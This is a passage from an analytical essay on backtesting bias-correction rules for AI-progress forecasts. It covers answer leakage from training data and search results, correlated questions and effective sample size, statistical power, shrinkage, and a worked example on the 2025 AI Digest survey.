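This objection applies to part of Li and colleagues' evidence. On the same questions from late 2024, a DeepSeek model with a later cutoff scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, but the DeepSeek model was also trained on several more months of ordinary news. Li and colleagues' stronger evidence is that each model's scores worsened abruptly at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for the DeepSeek model. The benefit of background knowledge should fade gradually, so a sudden jump is the sort of evidence Zhang and Stadie accept.

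They also offer a simple model of what a leaked answer does to a forecast. Let $P_0$ be the honest forecast, $Y$ the outcome (1 or 0) and $w$ the share of the answer that the model has absorbed. The forecast becomes

$$P = (1-w)\,P_0 + w\,Y,$$

and the Brier score falls by a fraction $w(2-w)$. Absorbing half of the answer therefore gives 75% of the benefit of knowing it completely, and absorbing 30% gives 51%. The table shows the effect of $w = 0.3$ on three forecasts of an event that happened.

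| Honest forecast | Forecast with leakage | Honest Brier score | Brier score with leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37% | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 65% | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 80% | 86% | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from surprising outcomes, which in AI forecasting are the sudden jumps that inspired the corrections. The same formula applies to a rule fitted to simulated forecasts. Every signed error shrinks by the fraction $w$, so a true average error of +0.20 would look like +0.14, and the fitted correction would be too small. Using the model itself to adjust human forecasts has the opposite effect, because its adjustments would lean towards the right answers and look far better in the backtest than they would be on open questions.

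To check the formula, Zhang and Stadie gave two copies of one model the same further training on 95 million tokens (word fragments) of text, except that one copy's text had inserted documents stating the outcomes of forecasting questions and the other's lacked the outcomes. With no inserted documents about a question, the copies scored the same. The informed copy's Brier score was better by about 0.01 after one document per question and by 0.063 after 64. At 64 documents, the advantage was 0.128 on the hardest fifth of the questions and 0.010 on the easiest fifth. Metaculus's own weighting and sharpening of the crowd's forecasts improved its score on yes-or-no AI questions by 0.025, a gain that a modest leak could easily produce.

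The formula overstated the effect on the hardest questions, where the model absorbed less of the answer. Standard estimates of the leak can also be too large. Measuring only the jump at the cutoff would have given an estimate of 0.052 for the informed copy, about twice the true average of 0.024. The inserted outcomes were 83% "no", which made that copy lean towards "no" on later questions and do worse on them.

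Measuring leakage in a real model requires something from outside the backtest, such as a reliable cutoff date or a comparable model whose training data cannot include the answers. With these, Zhang and Stadie found one clear case, a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff. They found no significant leakage in five other models that had looked suspicious, but their tests would probably have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.1.

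### Search results and question sets

Search results can reveal the answer to a model that was not trained on it. Paleka and colleagues restricted a search for "jan 6" to pages from before 2020, and the top results were about US politics. One had the wrong date, and another was an old article about the Electoral College, which a search engine would rank highly only because of the 2021 attack on the Capitol. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute. Removing pages that mention later events doesn't fix this, because those events also affect how the search engine ranks the remaining pages.

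Pages also change after publication. Alur and colleagues found this to be the main source of leaks in tests of their AIA Forecaster, an AI system that searches for information before it gives a probability. When they searched for information about a company's shares with a cutoff of July 21, 2024, the search service returned the price from July 2025, taken from a live display on the page. Updated Wikipedia articles also leaked later information.

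They then used a language model to look for leaks in the search results, and checked 502 of its verdicts by hand. It caught 16 real leaks, missed 9 and raised 65 false alarms. From this they estimated that 1.65% of results contained leaks. That may be too low, because the share of flagged results in the hand-checked sample was about three times the share in the full set of 4,411. If the unflagged part of the sample was random, the misses imply a rate of about 3%.

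The leaks made little difference to the AIA Forecaster's overall Brier score, which was 0.1159 with the flagged results and 0.1161 without them. Replacing its forecast with 50% on every question with at least five flags gave 0.1166. These checks cannot correct for leaks that the detector missed. Leaks affected OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b much more. They occurred in 17.09% of its searches and touched 57% of the benchmark's questions, and the model appeared to beat every other. The best reassurance came from live markets, where no answer existed to leak. On the 64 that closed during the test, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.1002 and the market price scored 0.1111, a difference too small to be meaningful with so few questions.

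Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measured how much leaked information drives a forecast. They split each model's written reasoning into single claims, checked when each claim became public, and weighted each one by how much it moved the forecast. On 827 questions that had resolved after every model's cutoff, leaked claims accounted for 0.2–0.6% of the weight without a search tool and 16.7–18.5% with a date-filtered search. These shares are weighted by influence on the forecast, so they aren't comparable with the 1.65% figure for search results.

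A second component that checked each claim and made the model replace the leaked ones cut the share to 2.7–4.2%. It lowered accuracy on older questions by 0.3 to 1.5 points, though some of the lost accuracy may have come from the leaks. But the method only examines claims that the model writes down, and Li and colleagues found that remembered answers influenced forecasts whose written reasoning appeared free of leaks.

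A backtest question can give away its own answer. Paleka and colleagues compare a backtest to a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The traveller can only know the answer by 2035 if it is "yes". Similarly, if a set of resolved questions assembled in 2026 includes "Will AI solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030?", the answer must be "yes", because a "no" could not be known until 2030. Early resolutions distort the record of date questions for the same reason. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published forecasting set and at least 10% in another gave away their answers this way.

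Questions that researchers write after the events are worse. News reports mostly cover things that happened, and a question based on one tends to contain details that nobody would have asked about in advance. On one such set, even weak classifiers exceeded 80% accuracy. An AI example would be "Will a model pass 50% on MATH by June 2022?", which only someone who knew that the score was 50.3% would think to ask. Keeping only questions whose scheduled resolution dates have passed removes ones like the time traveller's, but it doesn't make questions written in hindsight resemble those people would have asked in advance.

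Extra forecasts from models may not be independent of the human ones. For example, people had been betting and posting explanations since May 2023 on a question on the prediction market Manifold about whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A model that can read that page, or was trained on it, can repeat the crowd's estimate. If it does, its forecast gives the tester no new information about the crowd's bias.

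### Freezing a rule in public

The surest protection is to publish the rule before the outcomes exist and leave it alone. The published version has to settle every choice that hindsight could influence:

- the formula and its parameters
- which questions qualify, and how to code their direction
- whose forecasts to correct, and on what date
- the treatment of disputed resolutions
- the score and the baseline

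In July 2022, Steinhardt published the reasons for his forecasts along with the numbers. A year later, he saw that he had identified most of the sources of improvement on MATH but had forgotten that new models would train on more general data. Publishing the reasons for a correction rule would allow the same check. If a designer raises forecasts because people ignore trends, and the original forecasts turn out too low because of an unexpected invention, the rule will have helped, but not for the reason the designer gave.

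Zhang and Stadie's own tests show the value of committing to a plan in advance. They set a stability requirement beforehand for a method that detects leaks by rephrasing questions, and they reported that the method failed it on real data. They also departed from their plan in one calculation for GPT-5.5, which raised the estimated jump from 0.078 to 0.108. They reported both figures and labelled the second as a departure, so readers can ignore the higher one.

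Freezing a rule has drawbacks. With a one-year horizon, the first result arrives a year later, and it may reflect just one or two model releases. Forecasters may also read the rule and raise their own estimates, so that the rule corrects the same bias twice. Depositing a sealed, dated copy in a registry would prevent that. But a designer could seal ten different rules and reveal only the one that worked, so the registry would have to show how many rules each person had deposited.

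### Rules that predate the test period

A tester who can't wait can use rules published before the test questions opened. Prieto's analysis appeared on July 27, 2023, so forecasts made after that date are a fair test of raising benchmark forecasts. The slope that Alur and colleagues used is also protected from hindsight, because they took it from earlier theory.

Few people published complete rules. Prieto gave a direction and a category but no formula, so a tester who supplies the formula in 2026 chooses the size and scale of the correction with hindsight. Hindsight also affects which rules get tested, because people remember ideas that later seemed right. The claim that forecasters underestimate AI is now familiar, but Dillon's weak evidence that they overestimate it is not. A fair test of the rules available in August 2021 would have to include one that lowers forecasts.

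### Designers and models without the answers

Another approach is to have people who haven't seen the outcomes make the design decisions. This works best for routine decisions. Dillon reversed the direction of three yes-or-no questions by hand and excluded four others, such as whether a particular bot would win a tournament, as irrelevant to AI timelines. Someone with only the question texts could have made those decisions just as well. The approach works less well for designing the rule itself, because anyone who understands the questions also knows roughly how fast AI has progressed. Hiding benchmark names and dates would help a little, and Zhang and Stadie mention research on financial forecasts that used anonymised data. But many people would still recognise a score that jumps from 7% to 50% in one summer.

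Publication dates don't reliably show when someone learned a result. One participant in both Hypermind and the XPT skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result many months before the public. A rule designer who works at an AI company could likewise know results that everyone else expects to learn only during the test period.

A model trained before the questions opened cannot have learned the answers in training, but its stated cutoff may be wrong. GPT-4o normally answered that its knowledge ended in October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly dated that year's meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to November 15. They acknowledge that it might have guessed, since news reports in October had discussed a visit. Even so, they advise leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff or, more strictly, using only questions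 that opened after the model's release. Recent facts can also reach a model through the instructions that companies supply with it.

The larger problem with the AI record is that a model with no information about the 2021 questions would have to date from before August 2021, and such models are far weaker than current ones. Its errors would also differ from a human crowd's. Alur and colleagues find that language models hedge towards 50%, so a correction fitted to their forecasts would partly correct for hedging, an adjustment a human crowd may not need.

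Archived forecasts avoid most of these difficulties. ForecastBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new questions, stores what models predicted at the time, and Zhang and Stadie used these forecasts as their clean comparison for GPT-5.5. The questions in their collection resolved from the third quarter of 2024 onwards, so they add no evidence from 2021 or 2022.

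## Few questions, and questions that move together

Committing publicly to a correction rule keeps hindsight out of it but doesn't add test questions, and a list of resolved AI questions usually provides less evidence than its length suggests. For example, *AI forecasting two years in* describes forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023 by the Hypermind crowd, the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt. A tester who pools them has six forecasts but only two outcomes, both set by GPT-4.

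A single model release can now settle many questions at once. When Google announced Gemini 3, its table of results showed the model ahead of all others on nineteen benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. A crowd that had expected a weaker model would have forecast too low on most of them, and a tester who treated each miss as independent would see overwhelming evidence of bias.

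Paleka and colleagues describe the same problem in tests of AI forecasters. Many questions about American politics in 2025 depended on who would win the 2024 election, so a forecaster who treated one result as certain had about an even chance of scoring very well on all of them. A rule that raises every forecast about AI is a similar bet on fast AI progress. If a strong model arrives during the test period, the rule improves dozens of forecasts at once. A tester who compares several rules will then probably rank the one that raises forecasts most first, and its score will overstate how well it works.

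### The effective number of questions

Suppose the signed errors on $n$ questions each have variance $\sigma^2$, and any two of them have correlation $r$. Their sum contains $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $r\sigma^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average error:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1 + (n-1)\,r\big].$$

With independent questions the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$. The correlated questions therefore carry as much information about the average as a smaller number of independent ones:

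$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}.$$

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives this formula for repeated answers from one language model, where extra answers add little because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. For 12 questions with a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 12/6.5, or about 1.8. Adding more questions brings it closer to $1/r$, which is 2, but never above it, because half of the variance in the errors is shared and doesn't average out.

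| Correlation | 12 questions count as | 100 questions count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) solves the formula for the number of observations needed to reach a given effective number. At a correlation of 0.5, an effective number of 1.8 takes nine questions, 1.95 takes 39, and no finite number of questions is enough for 2.

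Questions with a different cause do help. If the questions fall into clusters of $m$ each, and questions in different clusters are independent, $m$ replaces $n$ inside the brackets. Twelve questions in four clusters of three then count as six. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) uses this version, and adds that a dataset's effective size depends on what is being estimated. In its data, the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for the median and 621 for the 95th percentile. A record of AI forecasts may likewise hold different amounts of evidence on whether the medians are too low and whether the tails are too thin.

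Correlation between questions also makes misses in the same direction weaker evidence of bias. All four AI outcomes that the Forecasting Research Institute reported from the 2022 tournament were higher than forecast. If the forecasts were unbiased and the questions were independent, the probability that all four would be higher is $(1/2)^4$, or 1/16. If the forecasts were unbiased but the four outcomes always moved together, it would be 1/2.

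A correlation of 0.5 gives a result in between. Suppose each error is the sum of two independent bell-curve parts of equal size, one common to all the questions and one particular to each. The four errors are all positive only if the common part is larger than the negatives of all four particular parts. These five quantities have the same distribution, so the common part is the largest with probability 1/5. For 12 questions the same argument gives 1/13, compared with 1/4,096 if the questions were independent. Twelve misses in the same direction with this correlation are therefore slightly weaker evidence of bias than four independent ones.

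### How strongly AI questions move together

Benchmark scores give a first guess at $r$. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how benchmarks rank the same models and finds a median correlation of 0.73. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

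The correlation has probably changed over time. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared four benchmarks in successive periods. The average correlation between them was 0.90 among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 0.43 from September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering began to appear. Twelve questions would count as 1.1 independent questions in the first period and 2.1 in the second. But the later figure comes from only four models, too few to confirm a break. Epoch AI's analysis points the same way, with a weak second factor that separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. Claude models did relatively well on agent tasks and relatively badly on vision and advanced mathematics, so a Claude release might settle the coding questions in a set and leave the mathematics ones open.

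These figures are probably too high for a backtest, because they are correlations between scores, while the formula uses the correlation between forecast errors. Later models do better on almost everything, which raises the correlation between scores on any two benchmarks that cover several years. Forecasters expect much of that improvement, and only the unexpected part enters their errors.

With enough clusters, a tester can estimate $r$ from the errors themselves, as the share of their variance that lies between clusters:

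$$r = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

*DiagnosticIQ* (2026) applies this to a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions, with about 45 questions generated from each rule. The correlation between questions from the same rule was about 0.9. Allowing for it widened the margin of error on a score of 75% from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Comparing models question by question had also made the p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if the models did not really differ) about three times too small.

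The AI record is too short to estimate $r$ reliably. The Hypermind crowd's errors on MATH and MMLU were 1.94 and 0.44 logits in 2022 and 0.25 and 0.88 in 2023. With each year as a cluster, the standard estimate of $r$ from these four numbers is −0.26, which would mean that questions from the same year are less alike than questions from different years. Two clusters are too few to show how much clusters differ. A tester can instead choose a range for $r$ in advance, such as 0.3 to 0.7, and report the result at both ends.

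### Finding the clusters

The most direct way to group questions is by the model that settled them, but this works only for questions that some model has settled, and only after the answers are in. Grouping by skill needs only the question texts. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes 23 milestones on which AI researchers were surveyed. Six are about language, such as translation and writing a history essay, six are about mathematics, science or code, four are about robots and vehicles, four are about computer games, two are about recognising images and one is about composing a hit song. A better language model would bring all six language milestones closer, and probably several of those in mathematics, science or code.

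The third way to group forecasts is by date, because people who forecast in the same month lack the same information. Most of the LEAP panel got METR's result for Mythos wrong, and the panellists' answers to other questions in that survey probably share some of the same error.

The groupings will often differ. A mathematics question and a coding question test different skills, but the same release may have resolved both. Merging overlapping clusters is the cautious choice, although it may leave only two or three clusters in a short record.

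### Resampling and leaving out whole clusters

A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of an average by recomputing it on many random resamples of the data. The ordinary version draws single questions, which treats them as independent. The version for clusters works as follows:

1. Sort the test questions into clusters, and for each question record how much the correction improved or worsened the score.
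2. Draw clusters at random until there are as many as in the original set, allowing the same cluster to come up more than once.
3. Average the score changes over every question in the clusters drawn.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages.

This method fails on the 2023 test of the MATH shift. The test's two outcomes form a single cluster, so every resample is identical. The bootstrap would therefore give an uncertainty of zero, even though uncertainty can't be estimated from one cluster.

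Leaving out one cluster at a time is easier to interpret in a small record. Steinhardt's four benchmarks for 2022 form a language cluster (MATH and MMLU) and a vision cluster. Their average shift is +0.58 logits. Without the vision cluster it rises to +1.19, a correction that more than triples the odds, and without the language cluster it falls to −0.03, which leaves the odds almost unchanged.

In its tournaments for AI forecasters, Metaculus takes a simpler approach and gives correlated questions less weight. It once asked whether each of 15 countries would confirm cases of a strain of mpox. The answers depended largely on whether the disease spread at all, so Metaculus argues that the 15 should count as more than one question but far fewer than 15. For a group of $N$ logically related questions, such as several thresholds for one quantity, each gets the weight

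$$\frac{\log_2(N+1)}{N+1}.$$

With these weights, three related questions count as 1.5 in total, and 12 count as 3.4, as they would with a correlation of about 0.23. The weights changed the rankings noticeably. One bot rose from 13th to 6th once its three bad misses on geomagnetic storms counted as 1.5 questions.

Metaculus can set such weights when it launches the questions, before anyone knows the answers. But the formula was meant for small groups. The total weight it gives a group keeps growing as the group does, while the effective number of independent questions levels off. Metaculus notes that questions in a tournament on one topic, such as AI progress, are highly correlated by design. Down-weighting a few obvious groups doesn't remove the correlation between them.

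Paleka and colleagues recommend several backtests, each with its own forecast date and resolution period, so that any one event affects only one of them. For AI forecasts with one-year horizons, that allows about one test a year.

### Did the 2016 and 2019 surveys expect too little?

Zhang and colleagues tested two whole surveys for bias, one from 2016 and their own from 2019. For each milestone, they combined the respondents' answers into one curve and read off the probability that AI would reach it by January 1, 2022. They then simulated whether each milestone had arrived, using a random draw with that probability, and counted the arrivals. They repeated this 10,000 times and compared the counts with the number of milestones actually reached. Judging every milestone at the same date avoids the problem of early resolution.

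| Survey | Expected arrivals | Middle 95% of simulations | Actual arrivals | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.92 | 1 to 7 | 2 | 0.95 |
| 2019 | 1.65 | 0 to 4 | 1 | 0.84 |

The two arrivals were a poker program that beat top players in 2019 and a program that beat the human benchmark on Atari games in 2020. The p-value is the share of simulations with at least as many arrivals as really happened. A small value would mean AI had reached more milestones than was likely under the forecasts. Values of 0.95 and 0.84 give no sign of that, but they don't mean the forecasts had a 95% or 84% chance of being right.

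These p-values are also little help in judging whether the researchers expected too many milestones to arrive. Zhang and colleagues report a two-sided p-value, but they computed it from the absolute values of the counts, which are never negative, so it equals the one-sided p-value. A simple approximation with nine independent milestones, each with a 43.6% chance of arriving, reproduces the mean, range and p-value of the 2016 simulation. It gives a 17% chance of two or fewer arrivals. The equivalent figure for the 2019 survey, for one arrival or none, is 49%, so there is no good evidence that either group of surveyed researchers expected too much.

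The simulation drew each milestone separately, so it left out the possibility that a better language model could bring both translation and essay writing. Correlation leaves the expected number of arrivals unchanged but makes very low and very high counts more common. If the nine milestones had a correlation of 0.3, the p-value for 2016 would fall from 0.95 to about 0.75, and the one for 2019 from 0.84 to about 0.55. With that correlation, two or fewer milestones from the 2016 list would arrive 36% of the time.

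Correlation between milestones has a larger effect on what the test could have detected. If the milestones were independent, seven arrivals out of nine would have been significant evidence, at the 5% level, that the 2016 respondents had expected too little. With a correlation of 0.3, all nine would arrive 5.7% of the time even if the forecasts were unbiased, so no result could have been significant.

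The actual counts are also open to dispute. Zhang and colleagues note that AI systems may already have been able to write a good history essay or read a passage aloud like a voice actor. As far as they knew, nobody had tested recent models on those tasks. For the 2016 survey, Levermore counted ten milestones met by February 2023, 13 months after the cut-off that produced a count of two. More generous judging may explain part of that difference, and several language milestones arriving together may explain much of the rest.

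### How many questions it takes to detect an improvement

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real effect of a given size. Suppose a correction improves the Brier score by $d$ on average, and the improvement varies between questions with standard deviation $s$. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level, the number of independent questions needed is

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8\,s}{d}\right)^2.$$

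With $d = 0.02$ and $s = 0.15$, this is 441. These values are realistic for a good correction. If events forecast at 30% really happen 46% of the time, which is twice the odds, a rule that doubles the odds improves the Brier score by 0.026 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Showing that improvement takes about 300 questions. Showing only that the forecasts were too low takes about 75 with the same power, so a tester can establish a bias long before showing that correcting it improves the score.

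Metaculus's review of its AI forecasts had 64 yes-or-no questions. If these were independent, the chance of detecting a gain of 0.02 would be about 19%. If correlation made them equivalent to only 20 independent questions, the chance would be about 9%, hardly better than the 5% rate of false alarms. Correlation also raises the number of questions needed, from 441 to about 1,230 if they come in clusters of ten with a correlation of 0.2 between the score differences.

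Tests of human forecasters against AI have the same limit. In the last quarter of 2024, Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with the best bot on 122 questions. The professionals did better, but after down-weighting correlated questions the p-value was 0.079, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

Researchers can also easily underestimate how many questions a test needs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested whether human forecasts on Metaculus moved towards those of language models after the launch of ChatGPT. The 179 suitable questions gave about 23% power to detect an influence of the size Spiro estimated. Spiro suggests that around 500 questions would be adequate, but judging by the standard error in the same analysis, 500 would give about 46% power, and 80% power would take about 1,300.

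### Shrinking a correction to fit the evidence

With so few questions, the average past error is a poor estimate of the true bias, and applying it in full will usually overcorrect. Shrinkage multiplies it by a weight between 0 and 1:

$$w = \frac{t^2}{t^2 + s^2/n}.$$

Here $t$ is the spread of true biases across comparable groups of forecasts, $s$ is the spread of single errors around the bias, and $n$ is the effective number of questions. The weight depends on how much true biases vary relative to how much an average of $n$ errors would vary by chance. If the biases and errors are normally distributed and the biases centre on zero, this weight gives the most accurate estimate on average.

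With $t = 0.5$ and $s = 1$ logit, two effective questions give a weight of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.5), or one third. When the correlation is 0.5, the effective number of questions can't exceed 2, so the weight can't exceed one third, however many benchmarks the tester adds from the same cluster.

For example, the Hypermind crowd missed by an average of +1.19 logits on MATH and MMLU in 2022. Two questions with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.33 independent questions, which makes the weight one quarter and the shrunken shift +0.30. On the four forecasts for June 2023, the full shift would have raised the average miss from 6.8 points to 11.7, while the shrunken shift would have cut it to 4.7. This is only one test, and the values of $t$ and $s$ are assumptions.

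The result depends heavily on $t$, which the record barely constrains. With two effective questions, halving $t$ to 0.25 cuts the weight from one third to one ninth, and doubling it to 1 raises it to two thirds. Shrinking towards zero is also a choice. Someone who believes that AI forecasts generally run low could shrink towards a positive number instead, but in 2026 that belief comes partly from the outcomes the test is supposed to predict.

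### Whether more AI forecasters add evidence

Language models can easily answer a question hundreds of times, but the extra forecasts add little to the record if their errors are strongly correlated. Spiro asked versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and it was about the same after removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. At that correlation, three models count as only 1.2 independent ones, and no number of similar models would count as more than 1.3. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

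Spiro compares this figure of 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but the comparison may be unfair. Spiro's errors are the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose two people's forecasts vary independently around 40% on every question, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If 40% of the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of 0.96, even though they share no judgment about any particular question. The 0.77 therefore partly reflects how uncertain the questions were.

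Mixing different models makes forecasts more accurate. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tried every way of dividing five forecasts among five models, with at most three from any one, on 113 Metaculus questions. The best combination used four different models. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, although Grok 4 was only third best alone. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could replace the other. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these differences, and 113 questions are few for measuring gaps of this size. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found a similar pattern when it fitted weights to a crowd of models. Models with more independent errors tended to get larger weights (a rank correlation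 of 0.48), while a model's accuracy had almost no relation to its weight (−0.08).

Better forecasts of the same questions don't help much in judging a correction rule, because the number of outcomes stays the same. If ten models each answer 12 benchmark questions, the tester has 120 forecasts but 12 outcomes, which count as about 1.8 independent ones if the correlation between questions is 0.5. The models could add evidence about their own biases by forecasting many new questions settled by different events. Applying that evidence to a human crowd would also require showing that the crowd makes the same mistakes.

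## What counts as an improvement

A correction rule can remove the average signed error and still make forecasts worse. Suppose someone gives four possible breakthroughs chances of 10%, 30%, 60% and 80%, and only the last two happen. The average signed error is +0.05, so the forecasts were slightly too low on average. Changing every forecast to 50% removes that bias, because half of the breakthroughs happened. But it worsens the average Brier score from 0.075 to 0.25, because it discards the forecaster's knowledge of which breakthroughs were more likely.

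Even a well-established bias can be hard to exploit. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) finds a systematic bias in the central bank's forecasts. But the Mincer-Zarnowitz correction, which adjusts new forecasts using a line fitted to past forecasts and outcomes, consistently failed to improve the bank's forecasts. A backtest therefore has to compare proper scores with and without the correction. The average signed error helps explain why the scores changed.

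### When a constant shift lowers squared error

Let $e_i$ be the signed error on test question $i$ and $\bar e$ the average over all $n$ test questions. Adding a constant $c$ to every forecast turns each error into $e_i - c$, so the average squared error becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (e_i - c)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i^2 \;-\; 2c\,\bar e + c^2.$$

The shift changes the average squared error by $c\,(c - 2\bar e)$, which is negative only when $c$ lies between 0 and $2\bar e$. The shift therefore lowers this error only if it has the right sign and is less than twice the average error on the test questions. If that average is 5 points, a shift of 5 lowers the average squared error by 25, a shift of 10 leaves it unchanged and a shift of 12 raises it by 24.

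The average signed error also moves closer to zero in exactly this range, so the two measures agree on whether a single constant shift improved the forecasts. They can disagree when the shift varies between questions, as it does in a rolling-origin test that refits the rule at each date.

The tester has to choose $c$ before seeing $\bar e$, so the shift helps only if the bias lasts. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, applied constant shifts to forecasts from long-running surveys of professional economic forecasters, refitting each shift every quarter using only past errors. The shifts worsened the forecasts of 11 of 12 macroeconomic variables, including GDP growth and unemployment. For one measure of inflation, the sum of squared errors rose by 42%.

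The same method improved all eight interest-rate forecasts, lowering their squared errors by 6% to 40%. Rates had fallen for decades and forecasters had kept underestimating the fall, so past errors were a good guide to later ones. In election polling, *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) describes a correction learned from the 2016 US election that cut the typical error on Donald Trump's 2024 vote share from 13 points to 5. According to the paper, the correction worked because the biases in the two elections were similar, but the bias may change.

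### The 2025 AI Digest survey

AI Digest's survey for 2025 is small enough to work through by hand. According to Dean and Lifland, it was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, and every question was optional. AI Digest recruited the 421 respondents mainly through X and its newsletter. Epoch AI reports that 73% said they had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they started out expecting faster progress than most forecasters in the record.

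The survey asked respondents to forecast the best score on each of five benchmarks by the end of 2025. One of them, RE-Bench, scores AI research tasks on a scale where 1 is the level of an expert's reference solution. The median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13, but scores on this scale can't be averaged with percentages, so the table shows only the other four benchmarks. It also shows the effect of correcting each forecast by the average error on the other three.

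| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result | Signed error | Shift from the other three | Error after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 | +11.1 | −18.2 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | +20.0 | +2.1 | +17.9 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 | +4.5 | +8.1 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 | +8.5 | −7.8 |

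The average signed error is +6.55 points and the average squared error is 152. Adding 6.55 points to all four forecasts, the best single shift in hindsight, lowers the average squared error to 110. Shifting each forecast by the average signed error on the other three questions instead raises it from 152 to 195, even though this reduces the average signed error to exactly zero.

The failure follows from how leaving out a question works. SWE-bench Verified needed a lower forecast, but the other three errors were all positive, so it gets the largest raise. Cybench needed the largest raise and gets the smallest. In general, if the errors have standard deviation $s$, correcting each question by the average of the others lowers the squared error only when

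$$|\bar e| > \frac{\sqrt{2n-1}}{n-1}\; s.$$

With four questions, the threshold is 0.88 standard deviations. The standard deviation here is 10.5 points, so the average error would have had to exceed 9.2 points. With 20 questions and the same standard deviation, the threshold would have been 3.4 points.

The procedure also favors the correction because it uses three of the results to adjust the fourth forecast. All four questions came due on the same day, so nobody could have made that adjustment in advance.

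Some of the forecast errors are uncertain. Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%. With the earlier figure, a correction based on the other questions raises the average squared error from 123 to 174. OSWorld's maintainers also replaced most of its tasks in July 2025, so the forecasts and the result concern somewhat different tests.

For Cybench, the survey gave respondents 35% as the current best score, although a US government evaluation had already measured 45%. If a correct starting point had raised the median forecast by 10 points, its error would have been +10. Applying a correction estimated from the other questions would then have raised the average squared error from 77 to 108.

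FrontierMath's error of +0.7 combines two misses in opposite directions. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of 24%, when the previous best was 2%. That score was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement, so their median was at least 16 points too low. People who answered afterwards gave forecasts that were somewhat too high. A tester who had only the pooled median would find almost nothing to correct, although each group needed a correction.

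An individual's errors could also differ from the crowd's. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, reported being somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks, so an upward shift fitted to the crowd would have made Cotra's forecasts less accurate.

Other forecasts in the survey needed different corrections. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but Epoch AI estimates that a current one would have raised the forecast only to about $19 billion. The forecast for public concern was too high. Respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Raising every forecast about AI would have made the revenue forecast more accurate but the public concern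 forecast less accurate.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings in several areas. For cybersecurity, model autonomy and weapons of mass destruction, the median probabilities were 60%, 65% and 30%, and Epoch AI counts all three as "yes". Doubling the odds improves the average Brier score from 0.26 to 0.13. But raising the probabilities by any amount improves the score when every answer is "yes", and all three answers depended on one company's judgments in one year. Dean and Lifland had expected the weapons question to have no clear answer, because OpenAI changed its rating system in April 2025.

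There is no general reason to widen the forecasters' intervals. Just over a third of the people who answered each benchmark question gave an 80% interval. Those intervals contained the result 81% of the time across the five benchmarks, but the revenue intervals did so only 58% of the time. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invites people to take a new version of the survey, so a shift fitted to the 2025 errors can be properly tested when 2026 ends.

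### The forecast to beat

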